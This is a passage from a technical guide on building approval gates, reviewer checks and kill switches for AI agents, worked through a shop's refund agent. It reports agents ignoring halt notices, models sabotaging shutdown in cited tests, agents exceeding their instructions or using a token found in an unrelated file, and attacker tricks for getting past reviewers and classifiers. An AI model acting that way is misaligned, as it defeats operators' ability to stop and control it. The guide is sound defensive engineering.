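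Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives an idea of how many approvals sorting actions can avoid. It sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's API and used Claude to classify them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

If a person spends 20 seconds on each call, reviewing 10,000 calls takes about 56 hours, while reviewing 0.8% of them takes about 27 minutes. The 20 seconds is an assumption, and people may well be quicker. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, 10,000 calls would still take 22 hours.

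The 0.8% figure may not apply to a builder's own agent. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, and coding agents make many file edits in a row that are easy to reverse. The study gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. By that standard, emails and refunds make up 1,200 of the refund agent's 2,200 daily calls, or 55%. A builder would get a much better estimate by counting a week of their own agent's calls.

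The 73% figure is an upper bound, because when Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. "In the loop" also covers much more than approving a particular call. So the figure doesn't show that people reviewed 73% of the actions, let alone reviewed them well.

The study also found that people approve individual actions less often as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones, where a turn is all the work Claude does between starting and stopping. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That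 is plausible, but Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some of the change may only reflect people eventually changing the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The reviewer-load calculation supports that. But watching an agent and interrupting it works best where mistakes are visible and reversible, and Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release. The shop can't rely on interruption for an $800 refund that reaches its commit point within a second.

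### How much reviewers catch

Pausing a dangerous call for review doesn't help if the reviewer approves it anyway. In a test reported in Anthropic's August article, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

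Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the dangerous command they were shown. Anthropic's automated classifier, a language model that judges whether an action is safe and authorised, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people and doesn't track individuals as they tire, but the pattern is consistent with approval fatigue.

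The article also gives the overlap between the two. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or a human reviewer could block a command, human review would add six catches to the classifier's 937, raising the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Six catches are too few to conclude much from that difference, but they give no sign that testers were especially likely to catch what the classifier missed.

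There are good reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier and reported the numbers while explaining its decision to make the classifier the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything they cared about, and a developer whose own files were at stake might check more carefully. Clearly dangerous commands are also the kind a classifier should be good at recognising. The article doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier blocked in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

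Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

### What independent studies found

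Reviewers did much better in Yan's study, where 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

Several differences could explain the gap with Anthropic's 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had good reason to stay alert, whereas a developer may click through dozens of harmless prompts before seeing a bad one. Approval also varied with the type of action. Among those who reviewed everything, 88% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

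Yan also had a separate group write their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. This group saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, but blocked only around 40% of the unrequested actions. When prompted about one of those actions, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything.

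This casts some doubt on the common advice to reduce prompts so that people pay more attention. Perhaps writing a rule made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, the result suggests that cutting prompts from 18 to 11 does little for attention by itself, though cutting them from several hundred to 30 could help.

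Developers' own accounts fit the idea of fatigue over longer periods. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to flatter themselves in such surveys, so the true figures are probably worse. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which suggests that reviewers respond when a prompt stands out.

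*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a proper decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file.

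Reviewer fatigue could make extra review counterproductive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review.

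An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's model, when the system sent most routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. These results depend on the fatigue Turan assumed, so they can't show how quickly real people tire. They still give designers a reason to treat a reviewer's attention as a limited resource, especially where customers or other outsiders can create requests.

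### Putting a classifier before the reviewer

Makers of coding agents let a model make most approval decisions because human reviewers perform poorly. Claude Code now uses Anthropic's classifier by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that can't change anything run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project. A classifier checks every other call, first with a quick yes-or-no decision, then more carefully only if the first check flags the call. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because an agent could argue convincingly for a bad action. It also doesn't read tool results, since these may contain an attacker's instructions.

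The full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

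Stating clearly what the user has authorised should help with this. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tests the checkers in three coding agents on 128 tasks, each with a defined set of targets the agent may touch. The shop could similarly give the classifier the ticket's order number and the maximum refund, so that it doesn't have to infer them from the conversation.

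A classifier can greatly reduce the number of actions that reach a person. OpenAI gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, its coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can affect. The remaining 720 went to a separate reviewing model, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. At 20 seconds per action, a person would have needed four hours to review all 720, but only one minute to review the three that reached the user. The snapshot doesn't show whether all 713 approvals were right.

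Codex's reviewing model can't widen the agent's permissions. OpenAI describes auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant." Similarly, the shop's classifier might decide on a refund that would otherwise wait for a supervisor, but it shouldn't be able to override the rule against sending it to a different card.

The builder also has to decide what happens after the classifier blocks an action. Asking a person to confirm each block could undo most of the benefit. If Anthropic's testers had made the final decision on the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, they would have approved 800. A warning from the classifier would presumably have made them more careful, though false alarms would soon weaken its effect. If ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, a classifier with the error rates above would block about eight of them and 40 safe actions, so five out of six warnings would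 be wrong.

Claude Code instead returns the refusal to the agent, which usually tries something safer. A person gets involved after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The shop's agent could respond to a blocked refund by asking the customer for a photograph or offering a replacement, and pass the ticket to an employee if that doesn't work.

These classifiers succeed with code, but they might not work for refunds. A coding agent's user normally has the authority to approve what the agent does, so the classifier can look for permission in the user's messages. The refund agent's messages come from customers, who may be lying. Its classifier would have to treat the shop's policy as the source of authority and the customer's message as an unproven claim. Even then, it couldn't tell from the refund call alone whether a photograph of a broken television was genuine or taken from someone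 else.

The shop would therefore need to test a classifier on its own past refunds, including known fraud, before relying on it. It should also run each case several times. Cursor's *Auto review* describes cases that its classifier allowed six times and blocked four times, usually because the instructions were too vague.

In the article announcing the new default, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. When it described the classifier earlier, it warned that the classifier doesn't replace careful human review of such changes. The experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because it measured people clicking through prompts in the middle of other work, not someone who reviews, say, three production changes a day and has time to investigate each. A classifier can still check those changes first, as long as its approval isn't enough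 to release them.

### Making the remaining reviews count

Reviewing a whole plan may be a better use of a person's attention than reviewing each step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The comparison is weak evidence at best. Most individual commands are safe and deserve approval, and people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because they spotted a danger. But the 39% rejection rate does show that users read plans closely enough to object.

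A supervisor who reviews a whole plan can also spot patterns that are hard to see in separate prompts. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle and the agent has to refund 300 customers. A supervisor who received 300 separate requests for $38 would soon approve them without looking. With one list, the supervisor can check that every order contains the recalled model, that no order appears twice and that the total is $11,400.

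The approval must then cover only what was on the list. The harness should allow those 300 refunds for those amounts and send anything else through the usual rules. Otherwise the agent could depart from the plan after its only review.

The shop can test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally adding a fake dangerous request to the queue. One might ask for a $600 refund on an order the customer never returned. The harness must record, out of the reviewer's view, that the request is a test, and ensure that approving it moves no money. The shop should tell employees that it runs these tests, but not when.

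One test each working day gives about 20 results a month. If the supervisor catches 18, the measured catch rate is 90%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. That is still enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who, like the testers in Anthropic's study, catches about one in seven. The tests may also keep reviewers alert by making bad requests less rare, although Anthropic used them only to measure attention. If the catch rate is low, the shop should shorten the queue or give reviewers more time before adding anything else for them to approve.

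## Building a gate that holds an action until someone decides

A customer writes that an $800 television arrived with a cracked screen, and the shop's agent calls the refund tool. The shop's policy requires a supervisor to review this call. The gate has to catch the call before it reaches Stripe, hold it unchanged for perhaps a day, and make sure the refund issued is the one the supervisor read.

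### The gate in pseudocode

The code below belongs in the harness or another program outside the model. The agent can request a refund and later receives a result or a refusal, but it never handles the approval.

```
when the model requests a tool call:
    call  = tool + arguments, in a standard form
    facts = order price, past refunds, original card   # from the database
    if policy(call, facts) is DENY:  log; return a refusal to the model
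    if policy(call, facts) is ALLOW: execute; log; return the result
    otherwise:
        save request r = {id, call, hash(call), facts, expiry, PENDING}
        show r to someone who may decide it
        pause the run

when a reviewer answers r:
    stop unless the reviewer may decide r, and r is PENDING and unexpired
    log the reviewer, time, answer, reason and hash
    set r to APPROVED or REJECTED
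    if REJECTED: return the reason to the model

before executing r:
    stop unless r is APPROVED and unexpired
    stop unless hash(call about to be sent) equals the approved hash
    look up the facts again; stop if the policy now denies the call
        or a fact the reviewer relied on has changed
    change r from APPROVED to USED in one step; stop if that fails
    send the call with r.id as its idempotency key
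    log the outcome; return it to the model

when r expires undecided:
    set r to EXPIRED; log; tell the model that nobody decided
```

An idempotency key is an identifier that a program sends with a request so that repeating the request doesn't repeat its effect. If the connection drops before Stripe's response arrives, the harness can resend the refund request with the same key without paying the customer twice.

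After approval, the gate sends the saved call rather than asking the model to make it again, because the model might write a different amount the second time. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software that agents use, guards against this by saving the tool name, parameters and risk assessment as a snapshot and continuing from it once someone approves.

The gate marks the approval as used before it sends the refund. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, treats its one-use permits the same way. If the harness crashes between the two steps, the refund is late and an employee has to look into it. If the gate sent the refund first, a crash could leave the approval still valid after the refund had gone out.

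If Stripe's response never arrives, the log should record the outcome as unknown, and the harness should check with Stripe whether the refund exists before it tells the customer anything. The agent shouldn't have permission to edit this log.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide from a company that makes search and monitoring software, recommends putting the decision at the top of the request, followed by the evidence, the exact target, the expected effect and the consequence of declining or doing nothing. For the television, the supervisor might see this:

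| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refund $800.00 to the card that paid for order 5512? |
| Why it is waiting | The refund takes the customer's 30-day total above $100 |
| From the shop's records | Delivered three days ago; price $800.00; no earlier refunds |
| From the customer | One photograph, unverified |
| Agent's reason | "Screen cracked on arrival" |
| Expected change | $800.00 leaves the shop's account; the order closes |
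| Way to undo it | None the agent can use; the shop would have to charge the customer again |
| If you reject it or don't answer | No refund; an employee takes over the ticket |

The agent's reason has its own row because it is only a claim. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026), the server likewise looks up the current policy, permissions and risk itself.

The request should show every argument in full, since an attacker could pad a long command so that the harmful part falls below the edge of the window. The code that formats the request can also introduce errors. If the payment provider takes amounts in cents, that code must convert 80000 to $800.00, and a mistake there would lead the supervisor to approve a different amount from the one on the screen. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a comparison of agent frameworks, found that every framework with structured arguments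 leaves this formatting to the builder. *OASNT* (2026), a draft internet standard, would require each approval to include one fingerprint of the action and another of the text the person read. An investigator could then establish what the supervisor had agreed to, though the fingerprints wouldn't prevent the mistake.

### Binding an approval to one exact call

If the supervisor's approval covered only the use of the refund tool, and not the amount, the agent could get a $40 refund approved and then send $400, either by mistake or because of instructions hidden in a ticket. Narasimha therefore binds each approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data of any length, and changing $40 to $400 produces a different one. The gate could compare the full arguments instead, but a hash fits easily into a log entry or a signed message.

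The gate has to put the arguments into a standard form before computing the hash. Otherwise "40" and "40.00" would produce different hashes, and the gate would block a refund the supervisor had approved, which is annoying but does little harm.

An argument that points to something that can change is more dangerous. A command to run "setup.py" has the same hash after someone rewrites the file. Lecture slides from UT Austin (2026) give an example that handles this problem, in which an agent opens a set of questions to one student. The action includes a hash of the questions and conditions that must still hold, such as zero attempts so far. The shop should likewise hash the full text of an email and its attachments, not just the template's name.

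A reviewer may want to change the action, perhaps to refund $400 because the customer is keeping the television. The gate should treat this as a new request with its own hash. For workflows where a separate system handles approvals, LangChain similarly advises creating a new job for a changed request rather than sending an answer that rewrites the old one.

### Why approvals expire

Circumstances can change between the request and the approval, even if the call stays the same. Suppose the agent requests the television refund on Friday and the supervisor approves it on Monday, but the customer has recovered the money through their bank in the meantime. The hash still matches, so the refund goes through and the shop pays twice.

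Rechecking the facts prevents this if they include bank disputes. LangChain recommends re-reading external data after a long pause, and *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* repeats its whole check after each approval. But a gate can recheck only the facts someone listed, so the shop also needs an expiry time to limit the damage from changes in the others.

The shop could give a supervisor 24 hours to decide and the harness ten minutes to act on an approval. Without the second limit, a harness that goes down just after the supervisor approves might send the refund when it comes back days later. Many builders will have to add such limits themselves. *Approve What, Exactly?* found five frameworks whose approvals had no expiry or single-use code of their own.

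### When nobody answers

Some tools wait indefinitely for approval unless the builder sets a time limit. Elastic's approval step has no default timeout, and Cloudflare describes one of its approval patterns as suited to waits of months or years. Elastic's sample workflow has a 30-minute limit, but it covers the whole workflow, so a slow investigation leaves the reviewer less time.

| Default | What happens to Friday evening's refund request | Where it works | Main drawback |
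|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | It lapses, and an employee picks up the ticket on Monday | Actions that someone can safely request again | Causes harm when doing nothing is costly |
| Wait | It is still pending on Monday | Actions that don't become outdated | Old requests pile up unnoticed |
| Escalate | It goes to a second supervisor after an hour | Urgent actions | Somebody has to be on call |

The shop would do best to escalate an unanswered refund request after an hour and reject it after 24. Elastic advises never treating silence as approval, which is clearly right for refunds, since a fraudster could otherwise get claims approved by submitting them at two in the morning. OpenAI likewise tells builders of cybersecurity agents to refuse an action if review times out or becomes unavailable.

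Rejecting a request that times out can also be unsafe. If the agent tries to stop a courier from delivering a $900 television to a known fraudster and the request lapses overnight, the shop loses $900. A longer timeout wouldn't help, so the shop should either allow that cancellation in advance or pay someone to answer quickly.

The harness should also send the model different messages when a supervisor refuses a call and when nobody reviews it. If the messages are the same, the model may tell an honest customer that the shop has turned down their claim when nobody has looked at it. After a real refusal, the model may try again with $799, so the harness should hold any further refund on that order for the same reviewer.

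The *Agent-First Tool API* design lets the agent continue with other work while a request is pending and notifies it when the decision arrives, so one slow approval doesn't freeze a long task. The shop's agent has little to do on a ticket meanwhile except write to the customer, and it might announce a refund that the supervisor then rejects. Pausing the run is simpler, and the harness can send the customer a fixed message saying that someone is looking at the claim.

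### Where the gate can stand

| Place | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing, though it may make a call less likely | Any call the model makes anyway |
| Harness | Tool calls that pass through it, judged with the whole conversation at hand | Requests that a script sends directly, and other programs with the same credential |
| Gateway between agents and tools | Calls from every connected agent, under one policy | Requests that go straight to the resource, and often the conversation behind a call |
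| The resource itself | Every request, whoever sends it | The reason for the request |

Prompts remain a common place to put rules. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. They found written policies in 14 of the production systems and counted five policy layers that depended on the model's compliance.

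Within the harness, the check should sit next to the tool that causes the side effect. OpenAI's toolkit runs checks on user input only for the first agent in a chain, and checks on the final output only for the last. If the shop's agent handed refunds to a second agent, neither check would cover the refund call.

A gateway suits a company with many agents because it can hold calls from all of them in one queue. Narasimha's gateway also exchanges the user's credential for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, so the resource can limit the agent to what that user may do.

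A gate at the resource is the hardest for an agent to bypass. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) puts one in the server that owns the data. If an agent requests an action it isn't allowed to take alone, the server saves a draft and returns a reason code instead of executing the action. The shop doesn't own Stripe, so it can't add an approval step there, but it can build a small refund service with a gate and give only that service the Stripe key.

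### Complete mediation

Complete mediation means that every path to a side effect passes through the control. Suppose the shop gates its refund tool perfectly and later gives the agent a tool for running scripts to produce sales reports. If the Stripe key is in a file on the same machine, a script can read the key and send Stripe a refund request that never passes through the gate. The token that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file gave it the same kind of route.

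Narasimha's design closes such routes by keeping credentials on the tool servers, away from the agent, and no tool returns them in its output. The network also blocks the agent's machine from reaching anything except the gateway, the model and the service that looks up internet addresses. A script then couldn't find the Stripe key or contact Stripe.

Other routes don't involve a credential. The agent might be able to issue store credit, which costs the shop nearly as much as a refund. Or it might mark an order as "returned" in the database, and a nightly job would then refund the customer. To find these routes, a builder has to start from the side effect and list every program, key and scheduled job that can move money to a customer.

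The shop can check its list by comparing Stripe's refund record with the gate's log each day. A refund that appears only in Stripe's record came through a route the gate doesn't cover. The comparison comes too late to stop that refund, but it would reveal the nightly job within a day.

A resource could also require proof of approval. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) points out that ordinary access control establishes whether someone may work within a certain scope, not whether a person approved this exact action. Under its proposal, an approver would sign the action with a registered key before execution, so a stolen access token alone would be useless. The proposal is an early draft, and the shop can't expect Stripe to check such signatures soon.

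### Approval features in four frameworks

| Framework | How to require approval | Can the rule depend on the arguments? | How the decision returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Call `interrupt()` before the side effect | Yes, in the builder's own code | As a value that resumes the run |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Set `needs_approval` on the tool | Yes, through a function | As an approval or rejection added to the saved run |
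| Microsoft Agent Framework | Set `approval_mode="always_require"` on the function | Not through this setting | As a message in a new run |
| Claude Code | Add an "ask" rule or use manual mode | Partly, by matching text or parameters | Through a prompt on screen or the builder's own program |

LangGraph provides the pause, and the builder must write the rest of the gate. The builder can put the interrupt inside the refund tool, so that it applies wherever the agent uses that tool. But any program that can resume the run can also approve the refund by answering "true". If a separate system handles approvals, LangChain advises treating that answer only as a sign that the operator has returned, and checking the other system for the decision.

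In OpenAI's toolkit, an approval normally covers one call, and *Approve What, Exactly?* found that the toolkit rejects a resumed run if the call's arguments have changed. The builder can also choose `always_approve`, which approves every later call to the same tool in that run. Using it for refunds would be a mistake, because approving a $150 refund would also approve a later one for $800. The sample rule in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* holds emails whose subject contains "refund", but the model writes the subject, so an email headed "Your money back" would go out without review.

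Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* describes an approval setting that applies to a whole function, so a shop that wanted to review only large refunds could split its refund tool in two, require approval for one, and cap the other at $100 in code. The builder can also list which tools need approval on a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* gives the example of requiring approval for "delete_issue" but not for read-only tools.

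Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a broad ask rule produces a prompt even when a narrower allow rule matches the same call. Ask rules also produce a prompt when Anthropic's classifier handles the other calls, so a team can use them to require approval for production changes. On some prompts, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". For a shell command, this saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same project.

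A builder who uses Anthropic's toolkit can supply a function, `canUseTool`, that asks a person for a decision. The toolkit checks this function last, so if an allow rule already covers refunds, it approves the call without running the function. When nobody has supplied a way to approve a call, the toolkit denies it in unattended runs in the default mode.

All four frameworks can pass a decision back to the agent, but the builder still has to establish who made it. The builder also has to test the gate, because published tests have found that some framework gates run an action with changed arguments or repeat an approved action.

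### How much one approval covers

Of the 21 production systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 15 could pause and ask a person during a run. The amount that one answer covered varied widely:

| One approval covers | Examples |
|---|---|
| One command | Manus, Cursor, Windsurf and Claude Code's manual mode |
| One call to a named tool | LangChain, ChatGPT Actions |
| A plan, then the finished work | Devin |
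| A whole session | An option in GitHub's Copilot CLI |
| Only actions that leave a restricted environment | Codex |

Agents usually asked for approval of each command, and their prompts often gave the reviewer little information. The manual prompts in Claude Code showed the raw command, while the default prompts in Manus asked for permission with almost no context. More detailed displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, mostly accompanied file edits and plans.

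The most common set of answers was yes, no, and some form of "always". Each "always" widens what the agent can do, and the survey found no production system that showed users how much the agent's permissions had grown during a session. A builder could add this with little work by listing the standing approvals at the top of each new request, with a button to withdraw them.

The survey relies mainly on public documentation, and parts of it are already out of date. Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but Claude Code's default classifier now makes that judgment alone for many actions.

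### Who may approve

Approvers should have the authority to take the action themselves. An employee who can't issue an $800 refund shouldn't be able to release one by approving the agent's request. The gate therefore needs its own list of who may approve what, and should take each reviewer's identity from their login. Elastic says a gate must record identity, but one of its sample messages takes the name after "Approved by" from the reviewer's free-text notes, where the reviewer could type any name.

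The person who asked for an action shouldn't approve it. A developer can reasonably approve a coding agent's changes to their own files, because a mistake would mostly affect them, but someone else should decide if they ask the agent to change the shop's payment system. A shop employee could open a ticket in a friend's name and then approve the refund, so the gate should check whether the reviewer is one of the people on the ticket.

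The agent must not be able to approve anything. This is easy to get wrong if reviewers answer in a chat channel where the agent can also post, or if the agent controls a browser in which a supervisor is logged in. A second agent that shares the first one's credentials is no better as an approver.

For very large or permanent actions, the shop can require two people to approve the same hash, and either can reject the request. The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how carefully both people read. If their mistakes were independent, two reviewers who each caught 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, would together catch about 25%. Two who each caught 59.6%, like the participants in Yan's study who reviewed every action, would together catch about 84%.

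Real pairs will probably do worse, because each person may assume that the other has checked properly. The gate can reduce this by hiding the first answer until the second has arrived. Even so, two people who approve requests without reading them give less protection than one who reads them, so the shop should reserve double approval for perhaps one or two actions a week.

### Approving several actions together

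An agent can ask for many approvals at once. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested five frameworks with a built-in pause, and in each one a single model response produced 20 pending requests. LangGraph matches each answer to its request by identifier, and OpenAI's toolkit lets a reviewer decide some requests while the others stay pending.

For a list such as the 300 kettle refunds, the gate computes one hash over the whole list, so nobody can add a refund after the supervisor approves the list. If the supervisor removes two orders, the gate creates a new list with a new hash and requests approval for the remaining 298.

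Each refund still needs its own idempotency key and its own check before it goes out. If the harness fails after 180 refunds, it can resume with the other 118 without repeating any. If a customer has already received a refund by another route, the gate should skip that order, report it to the supervisor and carry on with the rest.

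## Building a kill switch that stops everything the agent started

A supervisor looking through refunds held for review notices the same photograph of a cracked kettle in nine claims from nine accounts. The supervisor can reject the nine claims, but smaller ones are still going through without review, so the supervisor has to stop the agent itself.

Suppose the shop now also lets the agent schedule follow-up emails and start a second agent to compare photographs. Two runs are in progress, and one has started a second agent. Seven emails are in the ten-minute queue, a failed refund is due for an automatic retry, and 30 follow-up emails will go out in the morning. Ending the two runs would leave the second agent running and all the emails and the refund retry pending.

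### Asking the agent to stop

The easiest switch to build is a message telling the model to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often models obey one. Each agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes with read-only commands. After its first or second command, it received a notice that the operator had halted the operation and that it should issue no further commands.

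GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, did not stop in any of 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. In 20 of the trials, the notice appeared in the output of a command, and no agent mentioned it in its final report. In the other 20, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and every agent mentioned it in its report but had finished the task anyway.

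Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better on the same task, stopping in 16 of 20 trials even though the notice was in the command output. Four models also usually withdrew when a server's login banner displayed an instruction for AI agents to leave, doing so in 66 of 80 trials.

Munirathinam then used six models and a simulated task to compare asking a model to stop with enforcing the stop in code. For the enforced stops, the harness searched every tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop before the model got another turn.

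| Method | Runs that stopped | Actions after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent | 28 of 120 (23%) | 195 |
| Interceptor in the harness | 120 of 120 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of the 28 runs that stopped when asked, and the other five models stopped in only eight of 100 runs. The interceptor's perfect score is less surprising, because the code gives the model no chance to continue, but it does show that the code worked with six different models and didn't stop any of 60 normal runs by mistake.

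These rates are a poor guide to current models. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, and each model had only 20 to 40 trials per experiment. The server check was also short and harmless, so some agents may have been finishing it rather than ignoring the notice. A newer model might obey more often or less often, so the shop would have to test again after every upgrade. Munirathinam also cites tests in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task.

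The shop should therefore put the stop in the harness, and the harness should read its stop signal from somewhere only operators can write to. If it received the signal the way this interceptor does, a customer could stop the run by pasting the halt notice into a note that an order lookup returns.

### The stopping sequence

Each step in the sequence stops something that the steps before it leave running.

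| Step | What the shop does | What can still run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuse new runs | Stops the harness taking tickets and turns off automatic restarts | Runs already in progress |
| 2. Cancel current runs | Blocks their tool calls and ends their processes | Child agents, and requests already sent |
| 3. Stop child agents | Ends every run that descends from a cancelled one | Queued and scheduled work |
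| 4. Hold queues and scheduled jobs | Stops the programs that send emails, retry refunds and start timed jobs for the agent | Scripts with their own copy of a credential |
| 5. Revoke credentials | Disables the agent's account, revokes its tokens and replaces its keys | Requests with tokens that a service accepts until they expire |
| 6. Cut network or model access | Blocks the agent's machines, or refuses its requests to the model | Work that another company has already accepted |

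The kill switch refuses new runs first because a cancelled run can start again. The harness may treat the ticket as failed and retry it, and Kubernetes normally restarts a program that has stopped.

The shop needs to label child agents and queued work in advance so that it can find them later. The harness can give each ticket's run an identifier and attach it to everything that run starts, including second agents, queued emails and scheduled jobs. The switch can then stop everything with that identifier. Without the identifier, someone has to work out which of the morning's follow-up emails came from the faulty runs.

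An agent that can run shell commands can also start an unlabeled background program, which may continue after the run ends. If each run has its own container, an isolated environment for its programs, shutting down the container stops these programs too.

Step 4 holds queued work instead of deleting it because some of it is legitimate. Of the seven emails in the queue, six may be ordinary replies that customers are waiting for.

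Cutting off the model prevents the agent from choosing new actions, but a script it has already started can keep running without the model. Cutting the network stops that script from reaching Stripe, but it doesn't stop a follow-up email that the shop has already scheduled with an outside mail service. The shop has to cancel that email with the mail service.

One button can carry out all six steps at once. If people do them by hand, the order should depend on the problem. If an attacker may have copied a token, revoking credentials comes first, because the attacker could use it without the agent.

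If only the shop's own refund service holds the Stripe key, that service can refuse every request made on the agent's behalf, whichever program sends it. The supervisor can then stop refunds within seconds, before working through the rest of the sequence. A refund request sent just before the stop can still reach Stripe, so the shop has to check what happened to each request in progress.

### Why a token can outlive a disabled account

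Many access tokens are signed records of who holds them, what the holder may do and when they expire. A service that receives one can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the system that issued it. Disabling the agent's account prevents the issuer from creating more tokens, but the service still accepts existing ones. Okta warns that in its own product, existing tokens remain valid until they expire unless an administrator revokes them.

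Revoking a token works only if the service that receives it checks for revocation. The service can check every token with the issuer, which makes revocation almost immediate, but then an outage at the issuer also stops the service. Many builders instead use short-lived tokens and accept a short delay before access ends.

That delay can be expensive. Suppose a thief has copied a token with 50 minutes left and uses it to request a $40 refund every second. By the time the token expires, the thief has requested $120,000. A token with five minutes left would limit this to $12,000. The $1,000 hourly limit on unreviewed refunds would reduce the loss further, but only if the refund service enforces it, because the thief has bypassed the harness.

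API keys are often worse, because many never expire. If the shop's agent and its online checkout use the same Stripe key, revoking the key also stops the shop from taking payments. A supervisor who knows that will be slow to revoke it, so the agent should have its own key. Databases need a separate check, since some keep a connection open after an administrator disables the account that opened it.

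A builder should list every credential the agent can use, its maximum remaining life, and the person who can revoke it. The time a revoked credential keeps working may differ from what the documentation states. To measure it, the builder can revoke a credential in a test account and repeat a harmless request every few seconds until the service refuses it.

### How much to stop

The switch should offer several scopes, because stopping too little lets the harm continue and stopping too much causes new harm.

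| Scope | When it fits | What it costs the shop | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
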